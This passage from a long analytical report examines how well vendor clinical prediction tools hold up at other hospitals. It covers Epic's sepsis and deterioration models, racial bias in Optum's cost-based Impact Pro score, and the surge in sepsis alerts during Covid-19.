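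Epic's own figures come from even fewer sites, with one to three per model. For readmission, Epic reported an interval of 0.73 to 0.74 from a single site. The interval is narrow because the site had many patients, but it doesn't account for differences between hospitals. Patel and colleagues emphasize that Epic's intervals for three models do not overlap with theirs. For readmission, this is therefore weak evidence against Epic. The evidence is much stronger for the sepsis model, because every outside result was below Epic's range.

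### Where Epic's figures held up

The readmission model did better than its pooled average suggests. One of the seven results, an AUROC of 0.51, comes from 467 patients receiving intravenous antibiotics outside the hospital. Another comes from cancer patients and a third from Switzerland. The remaining four come from ordinary admissions at three Duke hospitals and Denver Health, and their unweighted average is 0.73, the same as Epic's figure. The model reached 0.76 at Duke Raleigh Hospital.

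A model's AUROC tends to be lower when the patients are similar to one another, because fewer pairs are as easy to rank as a healthy 30-year-old and an 80-year-old with heart failure. This probably explains some of the large gap for the end-of-life index. Two of its three outside tests included only cancer patients, and one of these measured death within six months, although the index predicts death within a year. In the third test, of 215,731 people aged 65 and over, the AUROC was 0.82, which is still well below Epic's 0.89 but closer to it than the average of 0.76.

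The no-show model performed poorly. Its AUROC was 0.58 in a test of 92,457 outpatients and 0.65 in a smaller test of people with HIV.

Patel and colleagues' statement that none of Epic's tools exceeded an AUROC of 0.79 is true only of the five averages. Two other models had one outside test each and did well. At the Mayo Clinic, the model for death in intensive care had an AUROC of 0.89, against 0.90 in Epic's documentation. At Brigham and Women's Hospital, the model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed reached 0.84.

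The Deterioration Index has the most outside evidence and comes closest to the vendor's claim, with an average AUROC of 0.79 against the claimed 0.80. About two-thirds of the patients in that average come from *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024), which compared six warning scores at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. In that study, the index had an AUROC of 0.81 overall and between 0.73 and 0.86 at individual hospitals. It was lowest at the hospital with the oldest patients and the highest rates of death and transfer to intensive care, and highest at the hospital with the fewest transfers.

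Because Edelson and colleagues ran all six scores on the same patients, their comparison also helps separate a weakness in the model from the difficulty of the patients. Between the hospital where Epic's index did best and the one where it did worst, its AUROC fell by 0.13. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a public score that a nurse can work out by hand, fell by 0.09, and eCART, a commercial machine-learning score, fell by 0.07. The patients at the second hospital were evidently harder for every score to rank, but Epic's index fell more than NEWS and eCART did.

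NEWS also did slightly better than Epic's index overall, at 0.83. When the researchers set thresholds at which both scores caught about half of the deteriorating patients, 9.5% of the NEWS alerts were correct, compared with 6.3% of the index's. eCART did best, at 0.90, but at least one author is affiliated with its maker, AgileMD. That conflict of interest matters less for the comparison between the index and NEWS, because NEWS is free. Two earlier studies, at Michigan and Vanderbilt, had found the index somewhat better than NEWS. A model can match its vendor's figure and still have no clear advantage over a free alternative.

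The match depends on which of Epic's figures one uses. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) reports that Epic first evaluated the index per hospital stay and got an average of 0.80. In late 2022 Epic began to evaluate each score separately, which it considered closer to what clinicians experience, and the average fell to 0.71. Byrd and colleagues used both methods at eight Midwestern hospitals where the index ran silently, so no clinician acted on it. They got 0.69 per stay, well below Epic's 0.80, and 0.76 per score, better than Epic's 0.71. The review does not include this study, but one more result would barely have changed its average.

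Byrd and colleagues also found that the index consistently overstated patients' risk. To catch half of the cases, staff would have had to check 48 high scores for each true one. When the researchers read the records of 50 patients who had deteriorated, they found no clearly preventable case, mostly because staff already knew these patients were critically ill.

Results were more encouraging in New Jersey, where RWJBarnabas Health set up the index to notify rapid response teams automatically at 11 hospitals. The death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. The teams saw 37.5% of these patients, up from 25.3%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. If the program caused the whole drop in deaths, it prevented about one death for every 22 high-risk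 patients, which is a very large benefit.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so it can't isolate the effect of the score. The researchers credit staff training and the response teams along with the alerts, and one attributed the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm."

### What another hospital's test is worth

If the network in the study by Lyons and colleagues had tested version 1 only at hospital C, it would have found an AUROC of 0.72, perhaps judged that acceptable, and switched the model on at hospital A, where the AUROC was 0.54. A single bad result can be just as misleading. The Deterioration Index had an AUROC of 0.63 in a test on 500 Covid-19 patients, and a hospital that read only that study would have turned down a model that reached 0.85 elsewhere.

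The outside results still carry over in part from one hospital to another. For the sepsis model, they average about 0.15 below the middle of Epic's range, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. This average shortfall is common to all the hospitals and is the part relevant to correlated failure, although some of it reflects Epic's more generous way of counting. The variation around the average is specific to each hospital. The Deterioration Index results vary about as much but have practically no common shortfall.

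A common shortfall this large is fairly easy to detect. With these numbers, roughly 19 in 20 hospitals would have found version 1 below Epic's range if they had tested it as the outside researchers did. One careful test at almost any customer in 2018 would probably have shown that the advertised figure was too high. Other customers still could not have learned from that test how the model performed on their own patients. The same limit applies to testing version 2 at a single hospital, since its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 in the multicenter study by Wong and colleagues.

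A hospital without the staff to test a model itself might look for a published test from a hospital with similar patients. It would also want to know which patients Epic had developed and tested the model on. In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) checked the documentation of 12 Epic models for 220 items drawn from 15 sets of reporting guidelines. The median model's documentation covered 39% of the items, and the documentation often lacked information on external validation and fairness. Byrd and colleagues note that Epic did not report the Deterioration Index's performance by race, ethnicity, age or sex.

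## A risk score with the same bias at every client

The outside tests of Epic's models measured how well each model predicted its outcome. A score can pass that kind of test everywhere and still send help to the wrong people if its developer chose the wrong outcome to predict. The best-documented example is Impact Pro, which Optum, the health services arm of UnitedHealth Group, sold to hospitals and insurers.

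In October 2019 *Science* published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, who had studied the score at one large academic hospital. The paper does not name the product, but New York officials did in a letter to UnitedHealth, according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. Health systems and insurers were applying this class of scores to roughly 200 million people in the US each year, by industry estimates. For the studied product alone, PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* gives 100 million people, and *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) gives more than 70 million.

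### How the score chose patients

Health systems used the score to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programs, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems want to give them to the patients who will benefit most, and they generally assume these are the patients with the greatest needs.

The software received a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. It used these to predict the patient's total medical spending the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for its program if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors and asked the doctors to consider enrolling them.

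There were reasons to predict spending. The programs exist partly to save money, and sick people cost more on average. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost efficiently summarizes a person's health needs and is available in many datasets without cleaning.

But spending depends on getting care as well as on needing it. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the causes include distrust of the health system, differences in how doctors treat Black patients, and poverty, which makes it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work.

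Suppose white patients cost an average of $5,000 a year per chronic illness and Black patients $4,000. A perfect forecast of spending would give the same score, $20,000, to a white patient with four illnesses and a Black patient with five. Making the forecast more accurate would not help, because it already predicts spending correctly.

### Comparing patients with the same score

The study used data from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. Many appeared in more than one year, which gave about 100,000 patient-years. The researchers grouped patients by score and compared the health of Black and white patients within each group. Black and white patients with the same score should have been equally sick if the score measured need equally well for both.

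Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among white patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia at the same scores. These severity measurements are an important check on the count of diagnoses, because people who rarely see a doctor may have illnesses that nobody has recorded. If that happens more often to Black patients, the true gap is larger than 26.3%.

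### What the correction would change

In a simulation, removing the bias raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, which is the paper's most quoted result. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. They could do this because they already had data on how sick each patient had turned out to be, which isn't available when an algorithm scores patients. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the rise to 46.5% to a change of prediction target, but when the researchers did change the target, the effect was smaller.

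The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome each one predicted, and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
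| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients. The selected patients then accounted for 12.1% of costs instead of 16.5%, which matters little if the program's main purpose is to help the sickest rather than to save money.

Doctors helped decide who enrolled, but they corrected little, if any, of the score's bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, against 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference was not statistically significant in their own test (P = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have raised the share of Black patients to 26.9%.

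### Why a client's own test would have passed it

The obvious way for another client to test Impact Pro on its own patients would have been to compare predicted spending with actual spending, because the score is a forecast of spending and the client has the claims to check it. In the top 5% of scores at the study hospital, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 and $4,995. These gaps are 3% to 4%, so even a client that broke its results down by race would have been reassured.

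Counting who was selected would not have revealed the bias either. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so the score picked out about 4.5% of Black patients each year and 2.8% of white patients. That difference was too small given how much sicker the Black patients were.

An independent review by the Society of Actuaries in 2016 also used accuracy in predicting cost to compare ten widely used algorithms, including this one. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* makes the general point that a conventional evaluation would have accepted cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity and cleared the model.

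Local retraining would not have removed the bias either. The researchers trained a cost model on the hospital's own patients (the first model in the table above), and its Black share was 14.1%, lower than the original score's 17.7%. The two figures come from slightly different samples, but they give no reason to think that a locally trained cost model is fairer. Training on local data can correct for unusual patients or billing, but the model is still trained to predict cost.

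A poor choice of target therefore differs from most of the faults in Epic's sepsis model, whose performance varied considerably between hospitals, though that model's use of billing codes to label sepsis was also a poor choice of target. The size of the bias in a cost score presumably varies too, because it depends on how much less the local health system spends on Black patients with the same illnesses. But wherever that gap exists, an accurate cost score will reproduce it, and the usual test will miss it. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* found the same kind of bias in models trained on a nationally representative survey, so the bias was not peculiar to the study hospital.

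The usual test missed the bias, but a client could have found it by comparing the score with patients' later health instead of their costs. The hospital already had the scores, patients' race and their later health in its records, and the researchers had no contact with Optum until they had finished. Clients still needed a reason to make the comparison. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), by Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, describes how easily people can use a score without asking what it predicts. In one example, an analyst asks the team using a score which variable it predicts. The team replies that it predicts risk, and the analyst discovers only from the developer's promotional material that "risk" means next year's costs.

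Buying from a different vendor would often have made no difference. *How software infuses racism into U.S. health care* (Ross, 2020), an investigation for the news site STAT, found at least half a dozen other common products that predicted costs in a similar way. None of the developers of the most widely used systems warned users about racial disparities. In one case STAT examined, a white patient's score was four times that of a Black patient with nearly the same illnesses. Some products may not have had the fault. The consulting firm Milliman (2020) applied the *Science* paper's definition of bias to two of its diagnosis-based models for Medicare patients and found no sign of it, though the firm was testing its own products.

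The playbook gives more examples of targets that people may never have questioned. Nearly every US emergency department sorts patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which relies partly on a nurse's estimate of how many resources a patient will use. At one large academic medical center, the researchers found that the index was much better at catching critical conditions in white patients than in Black patients. The playbook also lists models that predict missed appointments, because they don't separate patients who chose not to come from patients who couldn't get there.

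### One repair for every client

After finishing their study, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk scores. The paper does not give the number of Black patients, so this total can't be converted into a gap per patient and compared with the hospital's.

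The researchers and the company then changed the target from future cost to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same patients, inputs and training process. The excess fell 84%, from 48,772 conditions to 7,758.

The argument for having one vendor is that a fault like this is easier to correct everywhere. A team working at one hospital had found the fault, and the vendor could confirm it on millions of patients and test a remedy without needing a new kind of model. In principle, the next release could then have corrected the score for every client. If each client had built its own cost model, someone would have had to find the same fault and argue for the same change at each of them.

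The 84% figure is based on chronic conditions, and the new index was partly a prediction of health, so the improvement might be smaller on another measure of need. Any faults in a new target would also reach every client. The playbook acknowledges that measures such as diagnoses and blood pressure are biased too, since they exist only for patients who show up, but describes them as far less biased than costs.

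*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) offers a partial remedy for a vendor that has only cost data. It compares how well simple and complex models, trained to predict medical costs, identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. It found that leaving out some of the inputs can make the selection both more accurate and more equitable. This is probably because a model with fewer inputs has less opportunity to learn which patients get little care for their illnesses.

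### Whether the repair reached the clients

The 2019 paper describes an unpaid collaboration with the manufacturer that aimed to include the improvements in a future round of development. It does not report that any client had received them. In December 2019, Nextgov's *Senators Want to Know How FTC, CMS Will Prevent Bias* reported that the company was still working on a fix.

According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading". Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* reported that UnitedHealth defended the model as highly predictive of cost, as its designers had intended. The researchers had also shown that the model predicted cost well, but they objected to using a cost forecast to decide who needed help, and UnitedHealth's defense did not address that. Ross found that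 the product descriptions of the leading systems emphasized directing resources to the neediest patients.

New York's financial services and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* states that the algorithm had broken no regulator's rule, but the New York officials called its results unlawful in their state. Neither the officials nor the company appear to have published the outcome. In December 2019, Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker wrote to two federal agencies and to health company executives asking what safeguards they had against biased algorithms, according to an announcement from Wyden's office, *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*.

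More than four years later, Obermeyer (2024) credited those letters with "a great impact" in written testimony to the Senate Finance Committee, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, but said that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today". This referred to the whole family of cost predictors, so it does not show whether Optum corrected its own product. Discussions of the case as late as 2026 still rely on the 2019 figures, and later measurements of the bias in Impact Pro as clients use it are hard to find.

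A corrected model might also have failed to reach the patients it was meant to help. Some clients have good reasons to want a cost forecast, such as budgeting, so a vendor might add a health score and keep selling the cost score. Each client would then have to notice the new score and switch its care program to it.

In his testimony, Obermeyer proposed that public insurance programs use their buying power to set conditions for algorithms. Developers would have to disclose what a model predicts, and could not describe a cost forecast as a measure of "health needs". They would also have to let their models be tested on independent data, overall and for protected groups. Obermeyer has some interest in this because he co-founded a company that runs such tests, though it offers them free. The disclosure requirement would cost vendors little, and a hospital that knew it was buying a cost forecast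 might have thought harder before using it to find its sickest patients.

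## The surge of sepsis alerts in spring 2020

The faults in Impact Pro and in Epic's sepsis model were present from the first day a client used them. In March 2020, the sepsis model, which nobody had changed, began to produce far more alerts at many hospitals within a few weeks because Covid-19 had changed the mix of patients.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, measured the surge in four health systems: the University of Michigan, NYU Langone in New York, Mass General Brigham in Boston and BJC HealthCare in St. Louis. They collected version 1's scores from November 3, 2019 to April 25, 2020 and lined them up by the week of the hospitals' first Covid-19 cases. A patient whose score reached 6 at least once in a day counted as one alert for that day. The counts therefore show how many alerts the model would produce at a common threshold,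 not necessarily how many staff saw.

| Week | Inpatients | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 4 weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

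The paper's main comparison is between the week three weeks before the first case and the week three weeks after it. The number of inpatients fell by 35%, because hospitals had canceled elective surgery to make room, but daily alerts rose by 43%.

There were 0.65 times as many patients as before, but each was about 2.2 times as likely to trigger an alert, so the number of alerts rose by about 43% (0.65 × 2.2 = 1.43). In the week after the first case, the daily total was slightly down because the fall in the number of patients outweighed the rise in the share who triggered alerts. By the end of the data, the total was 58% above the earlier level and still rising.

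In the eight weeks before the first case, the total had stayed within 7% of its average of 921 alerts a day. Hospitals have busy and quiet weeks at different times, which mostly cancel out across 24 hospitals. The surge did not cancel out, because many hospitals had it at once. The study's dates imply that the first cases had all occurred by about March 21, so the surges also overlapped on the calendar.

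The share of patients with alerts generally rose at the larger hospitals but varied more among the smaller ones. A small hospital has only a few alerts a day, so its figures are noisy, and some small hospitals may have transferred their sickest Covid patients to larger ones.

### How much the canceled operations explain

Wong and colleagues say that canceled operations and sicker patients can explain the rise in the share of patients with alerts. Cancellations alone could have raised the share from 9% to at most 14%, but it rose to 21%. The 14% limit assumes that none of the roughly 3,500 patients missing from the wards would have triggered an alert, so the other 6,634 would have produced the same 953 alerts a day as before.

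The drop in patient numbers therefore explains at most part of the rise in the share of patients flagged, and none of the rise in total alerts. The extra 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than those they replaced, patients whom the model scored too high, or both. The study can't show how many came from each group because the researchers did not check which flagged patients had sepsis.

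### Three kinds of dataset shift

Let X stand for everything the model uses about a patient, such as temperature, laboratory results and orders, and let Y stand for whether the patient develops sepsis. Let P stand for probabilities in the data the developers used, and Q for probabilities at the hospital now. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution, P(X, Y) ≠ Q(X, Y), so some combinations of inputs and outcome have become more common and others less common. A hospital should respond differently to each of three simple cases.

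In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, but a patient with given inputs is as likely to have sepsis as before. In symbols, P(X) ≠ Q(X) while P(Y | X) = Q(Y | X), where X is the inputs, Y is whether the patient has sepsis, and P and Q are the distributions before and after the shift. A hospital that cancels its knee replacements and fills up with pneumonia patients will get more high scores. If the model was accurate before the shift, each score still indicates the same risk of sepsis, and the hospital's problem is finding enough staff to respond.

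In prior probability shift, sepsis becomes more or less common but looks the same in the patients who have it, so P(Y) ≠ Q(Y) while P(X | Y) = Q(X | Y). *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains that Bayes' rule can correct the predictions without a new model. Karandeep Singh described the sepsis score as the percent chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours (University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*), so a score of 6 nominally means a 6% risk. Suppose the overall six-hour rate doubles from 5% to 10%. The odds of sepsis rise from 1 to 19 to 1 to 9, which multiplies every patient's odds by about 2.1. A patient with a score of 6 now has a risk of about 12%. The uncorrected score is too low, which gives the hospital a reason to lower its threshold.

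In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcome changes. In the simplest version, P(Y | X) ≠ Q(Y | X) while P(X) = Q(X). *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a hazy pattern on chest X-rays, which might have meant bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and Covid-19 afterward. *Shift Happens* warns that concept shift is generally hard to adapt to, because the relation has changed in an unknown way. The hospital can't simply rescale the old scores, so it has to retrain the model with data on the new patients or stop using it.

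### Which kinds the pandemic caused

The pandemic plausibly caused all three. *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* notes that the pandemic changed data collection, the mix of patients and clinical decisions, all of which affect a model.

The change in the mix of patients is the least doubtful explanation for the surge. Elective patients stayed away, and those who took their place were often very ill. Wong and colleagues cite an earlier finding that more than a quarter of hospitalized patients in the first wave died or needed transfer to intensive care.

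Sepsis probably became more common too, at least if one counts sepsis caused by the virus. *Sepsis Mortality Rates are Higher in Patients Hospitalized for COVID-19* (Little, Rubin-Miller and colleagues, 2020), a report from Epic's research network, found that Covid inpatients were more likely to develop sepsis than influenza inpatients had been in earlier seasons. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) found that 28.2% of hospitalizations with a positive Covid test at five Massachusetts hospitals involved viral sepsis. Those data run from March 2020 to November 2022, so the figure for the first weeks may have been different.

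More sepsis would explain only a little of the surge, however, because most of this model's alerts are false. Kamran and colleagues' results at Michigan, counting every score up to discharge, imply about 242 alerts per 1,000 hospitalizations, of which 39 involved sepsis. If sepsis cases had doubled and nothing else had changed, there would have been about 270 alerts. For alerts to double, nearly half of all patients would have needed to have sepsis. The surge must therefore have come mostly from a change in the model's input data for patients without sepsis, or for those with it.

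In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) emphasize that the pandemic fundamentally altered the link between an input, fever, and the outcome, bacterial sepsis. Covid also causes fever, but relatively few Covid patients had a bacterial infection. In *Bacterial and fungal coinfections in COVID-19 patients*, Nori, Cowman and colleagues (2020) found bacterial or fungal coinfections in 152 of 4,267 patients (3.6%) admitted in New York between March 1 and April 18, 2020.

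Suppose a hospital normally has 100 patients with a fever and a rapid pulse, and 20 of them have bacterial sepsis. Then 100 Covid patients arrive with the same symptoms, and 4 of them have bacterial sepsis. The risk for a patient with these symptoms falls from 20% to 12%, but a model with fixed weights still predicts 20%.

Whether to call this a change in the patient mix or in the relation between inputs and outcome depends on which inputs the model has. If a Covid test result were one of them, the model could treat the new arrivals as a different group, and the risk within each group might be stable. Version 1, from 2018, had no such input. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* notes more generally that an unmeasured factor can change both the inputs and their relation to the outcome, and proposes a definition of covariate shift that allows for this.

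Doctors' behavior may have raised the scores further. Many doctors gave Covid patients antibiotics in case they also had a bacterial infection, and antibiotic orders were among the model's inputs. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues warn in *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* that a laboratory test can inflate risk scores when doctors order it routinely as part of a standard set. Standard sets of tests for Covid admissions could have had this effect, but Wong and colleagues did not examine which inputs were responsible.

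*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* measured how far each input and the outcome had shifted for a model used across the US veterans' health system. The researchers then retrained the model without the inputs most associated with the drift and measured the drift again. A similar analysis of the sepsis model would show whether, say, temperatures or antibiotic orders had pushed the scores up.

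Other hospital models also had trouble, so the shared vendor was not the whole cause. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* tested models built on one hospital's data to predict death after surgery. For some of them, the AUROC barely changed but the trade-off between positive predictive value and sensitivity became drastically worse. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* found that every type of model it tested deteriorated significantly. The SIRS checklist, which counts signs such as fever and fast breathing, would presumably also have flagged a great many Covid patients. Wong and colleagues had no comparison group of hospitals with a different sepsis tool, so their study can't show how much of the surge was specific to Epic's model.

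### Michigan turns off its alerts

Nurses at Michigan reported that alerts had risen to levels that "felt untenable", Singh told the University of Michigan. The committee that governs the hospital's clinical AI, which Singh chaired, paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after the hospital's first Covid hospitalization. Wong and colleagues later found that the pause had coincided with a real increase in alerts, as the nurses had reported.

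It is less certain that the alerts were wrong. Finlayson and colleagues, including Singh, call them "spurious". But the 24-hospital study, which appeared four months later with Singh as last author, said only that the increase "could have resulted from dataset shift". The cautious wording fits the evidence better, since that study did not measure accuracy. Both papers use "dataset shift" a little differently from statisticians, to mean only a mismatch in the data that makes a model perform worse. The patients' data certainly shifted in spring 2020, but the alert counts alone do not show that the model became less accurate than it already was.

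Pausing the alerts was probably sensible even if many of them were accurate. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals built many of their sepsis routines around bacterial sepsis, so a correct alert for viral sepsis might still prompt the wrong response. Nurses also had less time than usual to respond. Even before the pandemic, version 1 had found few septic patients whom clinicians were slow to treat, so turning it off for a while probably did patients little harm, though nobody seems to have measured this.

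When a model malfunctions because of a new disease, Finlayson and colleagues suggest temporarily deactivating or retraining it, depending on the cause. Michigan could not retrain version 1 because its weights were fixed. It could have raised the threshold, but that would not have restored any meaning the score had lost. According to the letter, the committee decommissioned the model, but in November 2021 Singh spoke of Michigan's threshold of 6 in the present tense, so the alerts had evidently returned by then.

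### What other hospitals and Epic did

Much less is known about other hospitals. Singh said the rise in scores appeared to be common around the country. Wong and colleagues do not report whether NYU Langone, Mass General Brigham or BJC HealthCare paused their alerts, raised their thresholds or did nothing. All four systems are large and had researchers who could extract the scores. A community hospital with the same surge may have had no committee to hear nurses' complaints.

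There is no public record of Epic warning all its customers that the sepsis model might over-alert during the pandemic. Two Epic announcements from that spring discuss another model, the Deterioration Index, and don't mention the sepsis model. *Artificial Intelligence Triggers Fast, Lifesaving Care for COVID-19 Patients* (2020), published on April 22, promoted the index for Covid patients and said that Epic had enlisted Stanford and others to validate it for them. On May 18, Epic (2020) announced an update that helped hospitals measure the index's performance on Covid patients. By then 21 organizations were using it for more than 16,000 of these patients.

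Epic may have warned its customers privately. It regularly updated a white paper for them on managing Covid, with recommended settings and workflows. It may also not have known about the surge, if hospitals didn't share their alert counts and no one reported a problem. When the 24-hospital study came out, Epic did not respond to questions from Fierce Healthcare or from Jercich, who covered the study in *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows*.

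The May update shows that Epic could give its customers a new tool for checking a model within about two months of the first wave. A short notice about sepsis alerts would have been simpler to send, and Michigan's experience was relevant to every hospital running version 1. Finlayson and colleagues published their account of Michigan's decision in July 2021, 15 months after the pause, and the figures from the 24 hospitals followed in November.

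## The second sepsis model and the slow retirement of the first

Epic was already building a replacement for version 1 when the figures from the 24 hospitals came out. It began the work in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper, and released version 2 to customers in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* show that Epic now recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use. Patrick Lyons, who led the nine-hospital study of version 1, told STAT (2022) that the changes would probably make the model more accurate at many hospitals, even ones with very different patients.

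### What changed and what stayed common

Version 2 replaces version 1's weighted sum with gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the heart rate is above 110, and assigns a number to each final group. Boosting builds many small trees one after another, fits each to the errors of the earlier trees, and adds up their numbers. A fever can therefore count for more in patients with low blood pressure than in other patients, which a plain weighted sum can't express.

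Epic also replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition from 2016. A patient meets it when a doctor suspects infection and the patient's organs are getting worse. In the study by Wong and colleagues, suspicion meant a culture of blood or another body fluid and at least two doses of antibiotics, and worsening meant a rise of two points on a standard organ-failure score. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that Sepsis-3 didn't exist when it developed the first model. The development data did end in 2015, but the definition was available before UCHealth began using the model in 2017.

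The third change was that hospitals could train the model on their own data. Mass General Brigham's paper, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describes the process. Epic fixed the type of model, the inputs and the hyperparameters (settings that control training, such as the number of trees). The health system matched each input to the right field in its records and trained the model on about 250,000 patient encounters from the first five months of 2023. A hospital can also skip local training and run a "global" version, as Tuttle and colleagues did at Tufts Medicine in Boston. They report that Epic narrowed 900 candidate variables to 66 inputs.

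All the sites share a list of inputs, a training procedure and a definition of sepsis. The definition still depends on what doctors do, because a patient doesn't count as septic if nobody orders cultures or treatment. Version 2 therefore has as little chance as version 1 of learning what overlooked sepsis looks like.

### Four health systems test version 2

The largest test covers 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had trained the model locally. Wong and colleagues compared the sites at whatever score threshold gave 60% sensitivity.

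| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for want of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of all sepsis cases flagged | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

Epic had told the researchers in a video call that the AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.86 at its own three test sites. This time the outside results agree with Epic's, and two of the four are better.

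Following Epic's guidance, the researchers left out patients who became septic before the model could produce a usable score. The last row of the table multiplies the 60% by the share of sepsis cases that remained. At Michigan, the model could flag only about 42% of all sepsis cases at the chosen threshold. Missing the excluded patients is probably less harmful than it looks, because it was presumably obvious that many of them were ill when they arrived.

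The same threshold can perform differently at different sites, even after local training. According to Tuttle and colleagues, Epic recommended a score of 25 for a first evaluation. At Michigan, that threshold would catch fewer than 60% of the cases in the study, while at Emory it would catch more than 60% and raise more false alarms.

Version 1 ran silently alongside version 2 at all four sites, so the study also compares the two on the same patients. Version 1 had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, and version 2 was better at every site and every threshold. At 60% sensitivity, 7% to 14% of version 1's flags were correct, compared with 13% to 26% of version 2's. With version 2, staff would have to check about four to eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, instead of about seven to fourteen with version 1.

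Staff who respond to every alert face a higher proportion of false alarms. When the researchers counted each score separately and checked whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, there were 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one.

Version 2 also seems to depend less on doctors having already acted. When Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. But the alerts were live during the study, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that make a patient count as septic. That would make the model look more accurate than it is. The researchers found no significant change in the sepsis rate after the switch, which suggests this effect was small.

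### How patients who go home raise the score

An AUROC of 0.84 for version 1 is surprising, since Michigan had measured 0.63 in 2021 and the model scored no higher than 0.72 at any of the nine hospitals in the study led by Lyons. Much of the difference is probably because the four-system study included everyone seen in the emergency department, most of whom went home within hours.

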